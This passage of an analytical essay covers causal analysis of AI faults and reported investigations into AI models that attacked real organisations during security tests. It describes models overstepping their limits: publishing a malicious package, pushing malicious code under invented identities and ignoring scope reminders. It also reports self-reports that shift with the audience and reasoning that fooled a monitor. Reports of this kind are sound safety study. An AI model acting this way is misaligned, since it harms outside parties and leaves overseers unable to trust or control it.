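The main doubt about all these tests is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerges gradually from billions of documents may be more spread out. However, planted faults may be harder to find in one respect, because researchers often train the model to hide them, whereas a driving model that overlooks pedestrians at dusk has not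 been trained to hide that fault.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test the tools on natural mistakes, which nobody planted in the model. In one example, a short program calls randomNum(10, 2), which returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. This shows that the names were a cause of the mistake.

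Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits, some of which changed a model's behaviour, and asked an AI agent to predict which ones did. The agent saw the original conversation and could use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They chose these tools because the tools had worked on planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions, which is the result Bazzani and Mossing cited. This held for both target models and all three families of predicting agent.

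The researchers think planted flaws are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, that word may be active inside it although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" are already in the text, but the link between those names and the mistake is missing. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated such a link only 0.6% of the time.

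The comparison is limited because the agent could only read activations. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the mistakes were also simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.

They also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had been used to suggest why a model behaved oddly, including one in which a model answered English prompts in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without seeing any activations.

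## What it takes to name the cause of a single incident

Smoking causes lung cancer, but that doesn't establish that David's 30 years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses this example to distinguish type causality, which concerns events in general, from actual causality (also called token causation), which concerns particular events. Statistics about many smokers can support the general claim, but according to *From Type to Token* (2026), a claim about one event depends on what would have happened in that same case under different conditions.

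Most interpretability results are general claims, which can be true but irrelevant to a particular crash. Suppose that ablating some component makes a car brake sooner in 60 of 100 runs and later in the other 40. The component delays braking in most runs, but the crash may resemble the 40 in which it made the car brake sooner.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels, using a model's refusals as an example. At the first level, a probe can show that certain activations go along with refusing. At the second, changing those activations can show that they affect how often the model refuses. A claim at the third level is about one prompt that tricked the model into a harmful answer, and identifies which change would have made the model refuse that prompt. Evidence for a claim at one level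 does not justify a claim at the next.

Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about the effect of changing an activation, because researchers can rerun a network on the recorded input, whereas nobody can rerun a person's life. Their doubt is more justified for claims about what an activation means, such as that the changed activation was the model's representation of a pedestrian. Even with a perfect rerun, someone has to decide which changes would prove that a component was a cause.

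### Two stone-throwers

The usual test for causation in law and philosophy is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced B anyway. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. The test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

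The remedy is to hold part of what actually happened fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so suppose that it still doesn't.

| Change | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still misses | No | No | Intact |
| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Shatters |

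If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw was a cause. No similar test shows that Billy's throw was a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

Halpern turns this into a definition. Let M be a model made of equations, u the outside circumstances, and φ the outcome, such as the bottle shattering. The symbol ⊨ means that something is true in that model and those circumstances, and ¬ means "not". Square brackets contain values that someone imposes before recomputing everything else. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

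AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ

AC2: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, for some other value x′ and some set W of other variables held at their actual values w\*

AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 requires that changing the cause would have prevented the outcome if certain other things, a set W called the contingency, had stayed as they were. W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 requires that the cause contain nothing superfluous. Without AC3, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

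Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, also allowed the variables in W to be set to values they never had. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills a prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of B's gun counts as a cause of the death. Halpern's 2015 version avoids this result because it only allows the variables in W to be held at their actual values.

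A cause can also have several parts. If lightning and a dropped match could each have started a forest fire alone, then neither is a cause by itself, but the pair is. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. Similarly, the snowstorm and the gap in the training data each meet the definition if removing either one would have been enough for the car to brake. The investigator then has to choose between them.

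*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies these definitions to fault trees. Engineers mostly use fault trees to work out what can go wrong, but the paper uses them to explain why something has gone wrong. The electric brake, for example, fails if the wire is broken or both batteries are dead. If an investigator finds only a broken wire, the wire is the cause. If both batteries are dead as well, repairing the wire alone would not have prevented the failure, and the 2015 definition gives two causes: the wire with the main battery, and the wire with the backup battery. Neither pair is a minimal cut set of the tree, because a cut set is enough to produce a failure, whereas each pair is a smallest set of faults whose repair would have prevented it.

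### Degrees of responsibility

The more backups a cause has, the less responsibility it has for the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this responsibility by counting the other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

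For the 2015 definition, the formula becomes

responsibility = 1/k,

where k is the smallest possible number of variables in X and W together. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2, since one variable changes and one stays frozen. The 11–0 vote again gives 1/6, because six voters have to change sides together.

These numbers are not shares of the harm, so a responsibility of 1/2 does not mean that a component caused half of a collision. For the eleven votes, the responsibilities add up to 11/6. They also don't measure moral responsibility, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions. They define blame separately, to account for what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle is loaded, but none of them knows which. The man with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

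### A query with four parts

In a position paper from November 2026, Ko uses this theory to say what an investigator has to specify when looking for a fault in a robot's model. A fault-isolation query has four parts:

Q = ⟨X, x′, W, Y⟩

X is the component to change, x′ the value to give it, W the contingency to freeze, and Y the read-out, meaning the result to check. Ko sets four conditions for a good query:

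- Scope: X may include components at any step of the run, because errors can build up over time.
- Realisability: some sequence of observations could produce the value x′ in the model.
- Contingency: the investigator searches for W anew in each incident.
- Outcome: Y is the incident itself, judged over the whole rerun.

None of the six families of methods that Ko examines meets all four.

| Method | What researchers do | Conditions broken |
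|---|---|---|
| Probes and SAEs | Read activations without changing them | All four |
| Visual attribution | Mask parts of the image and watch the action or the run | Scope, realisability, contingency |
| Activation patching | Insert a value from another input at one step and check the immediate output | All four |
| Causal scrubbing | Swap activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and check the loss | All four |
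| Steering | Push activations in one direction at every step and watch the run | Realisability, contingency |
| Causal abstraction | Test whether activations behave like the variables of a simpler program | All four |

The verdict on realisability looks too harsh for patching. Some observations did produce the value copied from another real input, so taken alone it meets the condition as Ko words it. The problem is combining that value with the rest of the failed run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways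 that the model does not normally use.

### The robot that keeps going

Ko's toy robot starts 2 metres from a person and moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres during the 5 seconds of the simulation. Ten times a second, the policy sets the acceleration:

a = −2h(1 − s) + g, with g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

The hazard signal h is 1 whenever a person is in view. The suppressor s, which is always 1 here, blocks braking while the robot has a task. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever its speed v drops below 1. With h = 1, s = 1 and v = 1, the acceleration is −2 × 1 × 0 + 0 = 0, so the robot covers 1.7 metres in 1.7 seconds and the incident occurs.

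A probe on h would only confirm that the robot encodes the person. Masking the person in the image sets h to 0, but the robot still doesn't brake, because s was already blocking the brakes. Changing s is therefore more informative than either of these tests.

| Change | What the robot does | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues at 1 m/s | At 1.7 s |
| s = 0 at the first step | Slows to 0.8 m/s, then recovers | At 1.8 s |
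| s = 0 at every step | Settles at 0.5 m/s | At 3.3 s |
| s = 0 at every step, g frozen at 0 | Stops within about 0.25 m | None |

Patching the first step delays the incident by only 0.1 seconds. The robot's next action is an acceleration of −2, which is full braking, but once it slows to 0.8 metres per second, the drive accelerates it at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 metres per second squared, so it loses only about 5 centimetres. A researcher who checked only the next action would see full braking and might conclude that the repair worked.

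Setting s to 0 at every step keeps the brakes on, but the drive pushes back harder as the robot slows. The two balance when 4(1 − v) = 2, which gives v = 0.5. The robot still reaches the person, so the suppressor fails the but-for test. Steering s partway towards 0 brakes the robot even less.

The robot never slowed in the actual run, so the drive stayed idle (g = 0). Freezing the drive at that value leaves the brakes unopposed, and the robot stops. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause, with X = {s}, W = {g} and a responsibility of 1/2. Ko counts a component as one variable even if it is changed or frozen at several steps.

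The result also depends on how the investigator defines the incident. If the simulation had lasted only 3 seconds, changing s alone would have prevented the incident, and the suppressor would have had a responsibility of 1.

### Brakes on, drive idle

The rerun that identifies the suppressor includes behaviour this policy would never produce. The investigator holds the drive at zero, although the robot has stopped and the drive's own equation therefore gives an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Ko acknowledges this and says that such a verdict becomes weaker as the rerun moves further from the actual run.

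Halpern describes a case where the same kind of freezing gives the wrong answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only to make the bodyguard look good, and would not have added it without the antidote. With the poison frozen in place, the man's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. Most people would disagree, because the antidote only countered a threat it had caused.

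*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, points out that this story can have the same equations as an ordinary case of a backup, so the equations alone can't explain why people judge the two differently. Halpern and Hitchcock propose accepting a counterfactual only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" can mean either what usually happens or how something is supposed to work.

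For the robot, these two meanings may lead to opposite answers. The drive never stays idle while the robot is below its target speed, which counts against the suppressor as a cause. But a robot near a person is supposed to brake without accelerating again, and by that standard the rerun is more normal than the incident. An investigator would have to defend one of these meanings, much as a lawyer would.

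In Ko's defense, the rerun that makes Suzy's throw a cause is equally strange, because in it Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern note that one might want to exclude it for that reason. Anyone who rejects the robot's rerun only because it could not happen would have to reject Suzy's too.

The robot also resembles another standard puzzle, in which an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track and the two tracks rejoin before the station. The switch seems not to cause the train's arrival. Repairing the suppressor likewise sends the robot to the same place by a slower route. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that no train used the left-hand track, the switch becomes a cause, just as holding the drive fixed makes the suppressor a cause.

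Philosophers disagree on how to separate switches from backups. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, reviews seven definitions of causation that Andreas and Günther proposed over seven papers, and shows that the two philosophers changed their minds about this distinction. Their early definitions rely on the structure of the equations, and the later ones on whether the backup process would have been abnormal.

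Other researchers doubt that testing definitions on examples can settle the matter. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) returns to the older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. This does not clearly resolve the robot case either. The robot's initial speed and the active suppressor together guarantee the incident, but if the drive can react, the initial speed alone guarantees it and the suppressor is unnecessary. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that a universal definition has been hard to find and that some authors now prefer to use several.

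### Replaying the run and searching it

Ko assumes that the investigator can replay the incident in a deterministic simulator. The replay requires the original observations, any random noise used to generate the movements, and an accurate model of everything the robot touches. The person in the example stands still, but a real person might step back or forward when the robot slows.

Even a modest simulation error can change the result. If the simulator overestimated braking by 40%, a simulated repair of the suppressor would leave the robot about 0.4 metres from the person at the end of the 5 seconds. The suppressor would then appear to have no backup and a responsibility of 1.

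Searching for the contingency is harder still. Each variable can be changed, frozen or left to react, so n variables with two values each give 3ⁿ combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a tool that finds every minimal cause without trying each combination. With a limit of 180 seconds per case, it handled models of up to 28 variables, or about 23 trillion combinations. At 30 variables it finished only two-thirds of the cases. The variables described the network's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, not its activations.

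Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Caltais and colleagues show the same for fault trees. An investigator can limit the search to changing one component and freezing another, but the 7,175 features that Swann and colleagues found in one robot model still give about 51 million pairs. Testing them all at one second per replay would take about 20 months on one machine, and the search would miss any cause with two backups.

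A shortlist of likely backups would help, and the work needed to make one with Gong and colleagues' method grows only in proportion to the number of attention heads. They also tried something close to Ko's frozen contingency in a real language model. After removing the main heads, they froze the backups at their original outputs, and the model's preference for the correct name dropped sharply. But they averaged over many prompts, so this result doesn't explain a single mistake. And when they started by removing other heads, which did similar damage, the method ranked backups slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.40).

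### Choosing the components

The stone-throwing example works only because the model includes a variable for which rock hit the bottle. In a model with just the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's throws are interchangeable, and only the two together count as a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) concludes that a model needs variables for the mechanism, especially when there is more than one mechanism, but offers this as a rule of thumb.

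In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe a traffic accident that an engineer blames on the road, an educator on the driver's training, a sociologist on the nearby pub and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. All four can be right, because each chooses different variables. Once the variables are chosen, which equations relate them is a matter of fact that experiments can check.

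Responsibility also depends on how the investigator chooses the variables. If the suppressor and the drive were treated as one "task" component, changing that component would stop the robot, so its responsibility would be 1. If the drive were spread equally over ten features, freezing any three would be just enough to keep the robot out of range until the 5 seconds ended, so the suppressor's responsibility would be 1/4. The robot behaves the same way in all three descriptions. Ko accepts that the measure makes sense only if each backup is a single component.

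Ignoring how inputs affect one another can also produce false causes. In a case study of a US food assistance programme by Strobel and colleagues, it more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes reported this way were spurious under their model.

### From a cause to a repair

Ko argues that the difficulty lies mainly in badly specified queries, not in the methods. The robot example supports part of this, since the same patch gives different results depending on how long the investigator watches and what they keep frozen. But Ko's conditions also require finding realistic values and searching millions of features, both of which Ko lists as unsolved. The paper contains no experiment on a real robot model. Ko suggests testing the approach on planted faults, if they are realistic enough.

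Even a correct verdict could mislead an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an argument that people identify actual causes to find good targets for corrective action. In the robot, the definition identifies the suppressor as the cause, but repairing the suppressor alone delays the incident by 1.6 seconds, and preventing it requires changing the drive too. AC3 excludes the drive from the cause as superfluous, so the engineer would learn about it only if the investigator also reported what had to stay frozen. Ko calls the suppressor a persistent fault for this reason.

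For a repair, the smallest set of changes that works when the rest of the system can react to them may be a more useful target. Those changes may not be where the cause was. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the mismatch between where a fact was located and where editing worked remained even when the researchers edited five layers instead of one. A repair also has to work beyond the incident that prompted it. Repairing the suppressor and disabling the drive would have protected this person, but the robot could not then regain speed after braking, even with nobody in front of it.

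## Investigations of real incidents

The suppressor in the toy robot could be found because Ko wrote the robot's equations. In July 2026, Anthropic had to explain without such equations why three of its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It had a transcript of every run and could restart a model from any point, which is more than most accident investigators have, but it still changed its explanation within six weeks.

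### Three accounts in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which models reached the systems of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and were given no limits on where they could search, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then entered a security company's database.

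Anthropic initially judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. For most of each run, the models had written that whatever they found was part of the exercise, and Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what the models believed.

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's full study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9 and kept both faults, but renamed the first "biased reasoning". The company also conceded that the models' own statements had not been enough to support its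 confident July account of what the models believed.

The later explanation is compatible with the earlier one. If the partner had closed the connection, the models could not have reached anyone, and Anthropic still thinks that isolation would have prevented the incidents. The open connection would also have done little harm if the models had stopped at the first clear sign of a real company. Both faults therefore pass the but-for test, as do the snowstorm and the gap in the training data.

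Finding the incidents was also hard. The original search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only when staff were assembling material for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity.

### The same evidence in and out of context

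Anthropic's main method was to read the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote out between actions. The model clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, or 1% of the actions. For 72% of the actions, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the remaining 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real or simulated.

The investigators then showed each tool output to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. So the model could recognise signs that a system was real, but it almost never did so in the original run.

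The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, which the original model could ignore. They also hadn't read the prompt, which gave the original model a good reason to start from the assumption of a simulation. How much that matters follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(output if real) ÷ P(output if simulated)

Suppose an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Someone who starts at even odds should now put the probability of a real system at 80%. Someone who starts at 1%, because the prompt denied any internet access, should put it at about 4% and could reasonably go on writing "simulated". After five such outputs, the second person should be at 91%. This assumes that the outputs are independent, but a good replica of the internet would produce many convincing signs at once.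 Still, a model that reads hundreds of outputs and hardly ever reconsiders is not weighing them as evidence.

The model's answers to follow-up questions showed the same drift. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online at around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had grown.

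The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Describing the question as a private note raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%. The company argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of a belief. The model may instead have had no stable belief to report.

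The written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. One of the company's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Fault tree analysts would call this a common-cause failure, because the same bad reasoning caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor to fail.

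### Edited replays

To find out what the model's actions depended on, the investigators edited the transcript, restarted Mythos 5 from that point and compared the results. They first added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. In replays that started just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real about 88% of the time with these signs, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of these replays either way. In replays from an earlier point, it did so roughly 74% to 89% of the time, and the edits had no significant effect.

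A stronger edit did work. When a line in the preceding output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The investigators also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
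|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model followed the instruction right after reading it, but three turns of its own activity were enough to make it disregard the instruction more than half the time. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue what it was already doing also contributed to the model's biased reading of new evidence.

These replays are the strongest evidence in the inquiry because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. But each replay starts from a transcript that already contains questionable behaviour, which the model may just continue, and in the longer replays another Claude model generates simulated tool outputs.

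Anthropic's experiments also differ slightly from the test Ko describes. Ko would rerun the incident with the same random choices and change only the suspected cause. Anthropic's replays used new random choices, and even with nothing edited, more than half of those starting just before the commitment lacked the out-of-sandbox actions. The experiments can therefore estimate how an edit changes the probability of an action, but they can't establish what this particular run would have done.

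### Faint signals in the activations

If Mythos 5 suspected that the internet was real and didn't write it down, the suspicion might have left traces in its activations. Anthropic looked for them with NLA descriptions and T-lens word scores.

For 234 actions, the model's written reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. The NLA gave a "this is real" signal at 44 of them (19%), though the surrounding text contained no such language. The T-lens found raised scores for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched controls. Both results are consistent with unexpressed doubt that the environment was simulated, but the company called them inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive".

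That caution seems right. The difference in the T-lens scores is about one extra position in 29. NLAs confabulate, and the company gives no control rate for the 44 actions. A control rate matters because each action offers many chances for a false reading. Suppose that an action has 200 tokens of reasoning and that the NLA's description wrongly includes "real" at one token in 1,000. Then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18% of actions, would contain at least one false "real" by chance. The actual error rate may be much lower, but the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing it. The word "real" also doesn't always bear on the question. One description mentioned a real payment page, which could mean only that the page looked like the genuine product.

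The investigators applied a stricter standard to the follow-up answers, counting a signal of rationalisation only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. Of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this standard. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the model building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, after which it would probably have continued, so the NLA may just have been describing the text.

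The company says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the July account was wrong because it relied on what the models wrote. In practice, the company's September conclusions rest on comparing the same output in and out of context, and the same moment with and without an edit, and they would hardly change without the activation evidence.

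### One open connection, three different errors

All three models used the same kind of mistaken access, but different edits stopped them. In its replays, Claude Opus 4.7 stated that its target was a real company and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Another, an internal research model, tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica.

| Model | Edit | Result of the edit |
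|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | Outright statement that the host is public | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Contact with the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner forbidding access | Contact fell to 23%, mostly reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | Contact fell to 0% |
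| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | Stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by stating that the target is real | Stopping rose to 100% |

An engineer who knew only that all three models had attacked real systems might have tried the same remedy for each. Better evidence that the systems were real would not have helped Opus 4.7, which already accepted that they were. The edits are therefore more informative about the errors than the failures are, although none of them identifies a component inside the network.

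The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When the investigators replayed that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. This weakened a hopeful observation from July, when Anthropic noted that the stop was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The model may have stopped by luck, or it may have been bound to stop eventually if each action gave it a fresh chance, and one run could not distinguish these possibilities.

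When its instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, the same model abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that offering such an exit is an easy safeguard, whatever the fault in the network was.

### Looking for the fault in training

Investigators can find an error in a run without learning what caused it. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

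The most obvious possible cause was reinforcement learning, which might have rewarded convenient excuses. Mild forms of biased reasoning did appear in training, for instance when a model argued that a shortcut was technically within the rules, but for Mythos 5 the rate fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly or dishonestly and gave the excuse that the environment was only simulated. Most of these cases were computer-use tasks where the intended solution was unavailable, and in those tasks the environment really was simulated. The company suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

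Biased reasoning may not explain why Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents. It did so in 82% of runs, compared with 21% to 39% for the other three. Yet in simulated scenarios scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, it averaged about 4, slightly better than the others. Something else must have contributed to the difference, unless the score measures biased reasoning badly.

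The closest thing to a training fault is the company's decision to leave one kind of task out of Mythos 5's training. These tasks contained a legitimate obstacle, and the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The company trained one version with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it, but now calls that choice a mistake. A version trained on a larger set of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the final Mythos 5.

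The comparison is good evidence that the extra training helps, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from, just as a missing guard rail doesn't explain why a car skidded. It also used simulated scenarios. To attribute the July incident to the omission of that training, investigators would have to test the alternative version under the conditions of that incident, and even then they would learn only how the probability of the attack changed.

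Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, and the model attacked simulated outside systems in ways that Anthropic's ordinary models did not. This makes flawed training environments a plausible contributor to real incidents. However, the experiment shows only what such training can do, and Mythos 5 was trained differently.

### A second incident, with the internet switched on

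The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises in July 2026 for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

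Here too, investigators found an error in the prompt, which in some runs made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But the model behaved the same way in some runs that contained the instructions it needed, so the error can't explain its behaviour in those runs. In August the institute said it could not yet be certain how far the model had believed in a fictional scenario.

Two longer studies appeared on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI tested how much evidence it takes to stop the attack.

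Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements added, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

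This looks worse than Anthropic's result, where a single explicit line stopped the model from taking its original route to the upload. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, whereas these edits were in a summary that the model moved past within a few turns. The scope reminders in Anthropic's replays also weakened that quickly. Nobody has compared the two placements in the same incident.

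Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. People who use such assistants also have these files, so the file is about equally likely either way and, by Bayes' rule, should barely change the odds. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as one would expect from bias but not from carelessness.

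Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. This problem affects all such replays to some degree, because the surroundings in a replay are in fact simulated and a model can correctly identify them as such.

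The institute used written reasoning, questions and edited replays, and reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to check both diagnoses. Anthropic agreed in September to give METR transcripts and access to staff for an initial eight weeks, and the institute is sharing its own transcripts. Neither account includes METR's conclusions, so the findings on Mythos 5 come from Anthropic, which trained the model, and the institute, which was running one of the tests.

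### When the fault has a line number

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced this to three bugs in the software and hardware configuration used to serve the models, not to the models' weights.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the beginning of August and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. The second was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes return completely wrong ones, but only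 for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

These three faults were hard to find. They overlapped in time and caused different symptoms on different hardware. The company's tests didn't detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers had exposed the bug by removing a workaround that hid it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

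Yet little was in dispute once engineers had found the bugs. They corrected the routing, undid the misconfiguration and replaced the fast method with an exact one. A programmer could say where each fault was and compare it with the correct behaviour. The inquiry into Mythos 5 had far more complete transcripts, but it had no such location to identify and no correct behaviour to use for comparison.

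Training-data faults and serving faults can look identical in a model's output. The foreign-language replies of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 came from the training data, not the servers, but an investigator who saw only the wrong characters could not have known that. Running the same weights on other servers would be a quick first test that requires no interpretation of activations.

### Incidents rebuilt from public reports

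Most people who want to learn from an incident have neither the transcript nor the model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds incidents from public reports and tests the cause given in each report.

One of their examples is a coding agent made by the company Replit, which deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 although the customer had forbidden changes. The report blames a database that development work shared with the live site. ROGUE-AI builds an offline copy of the situation in which the software's tests use the production database, and a matched control in which they use a temporary one. For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, it estimates

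τ = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(¬H)),

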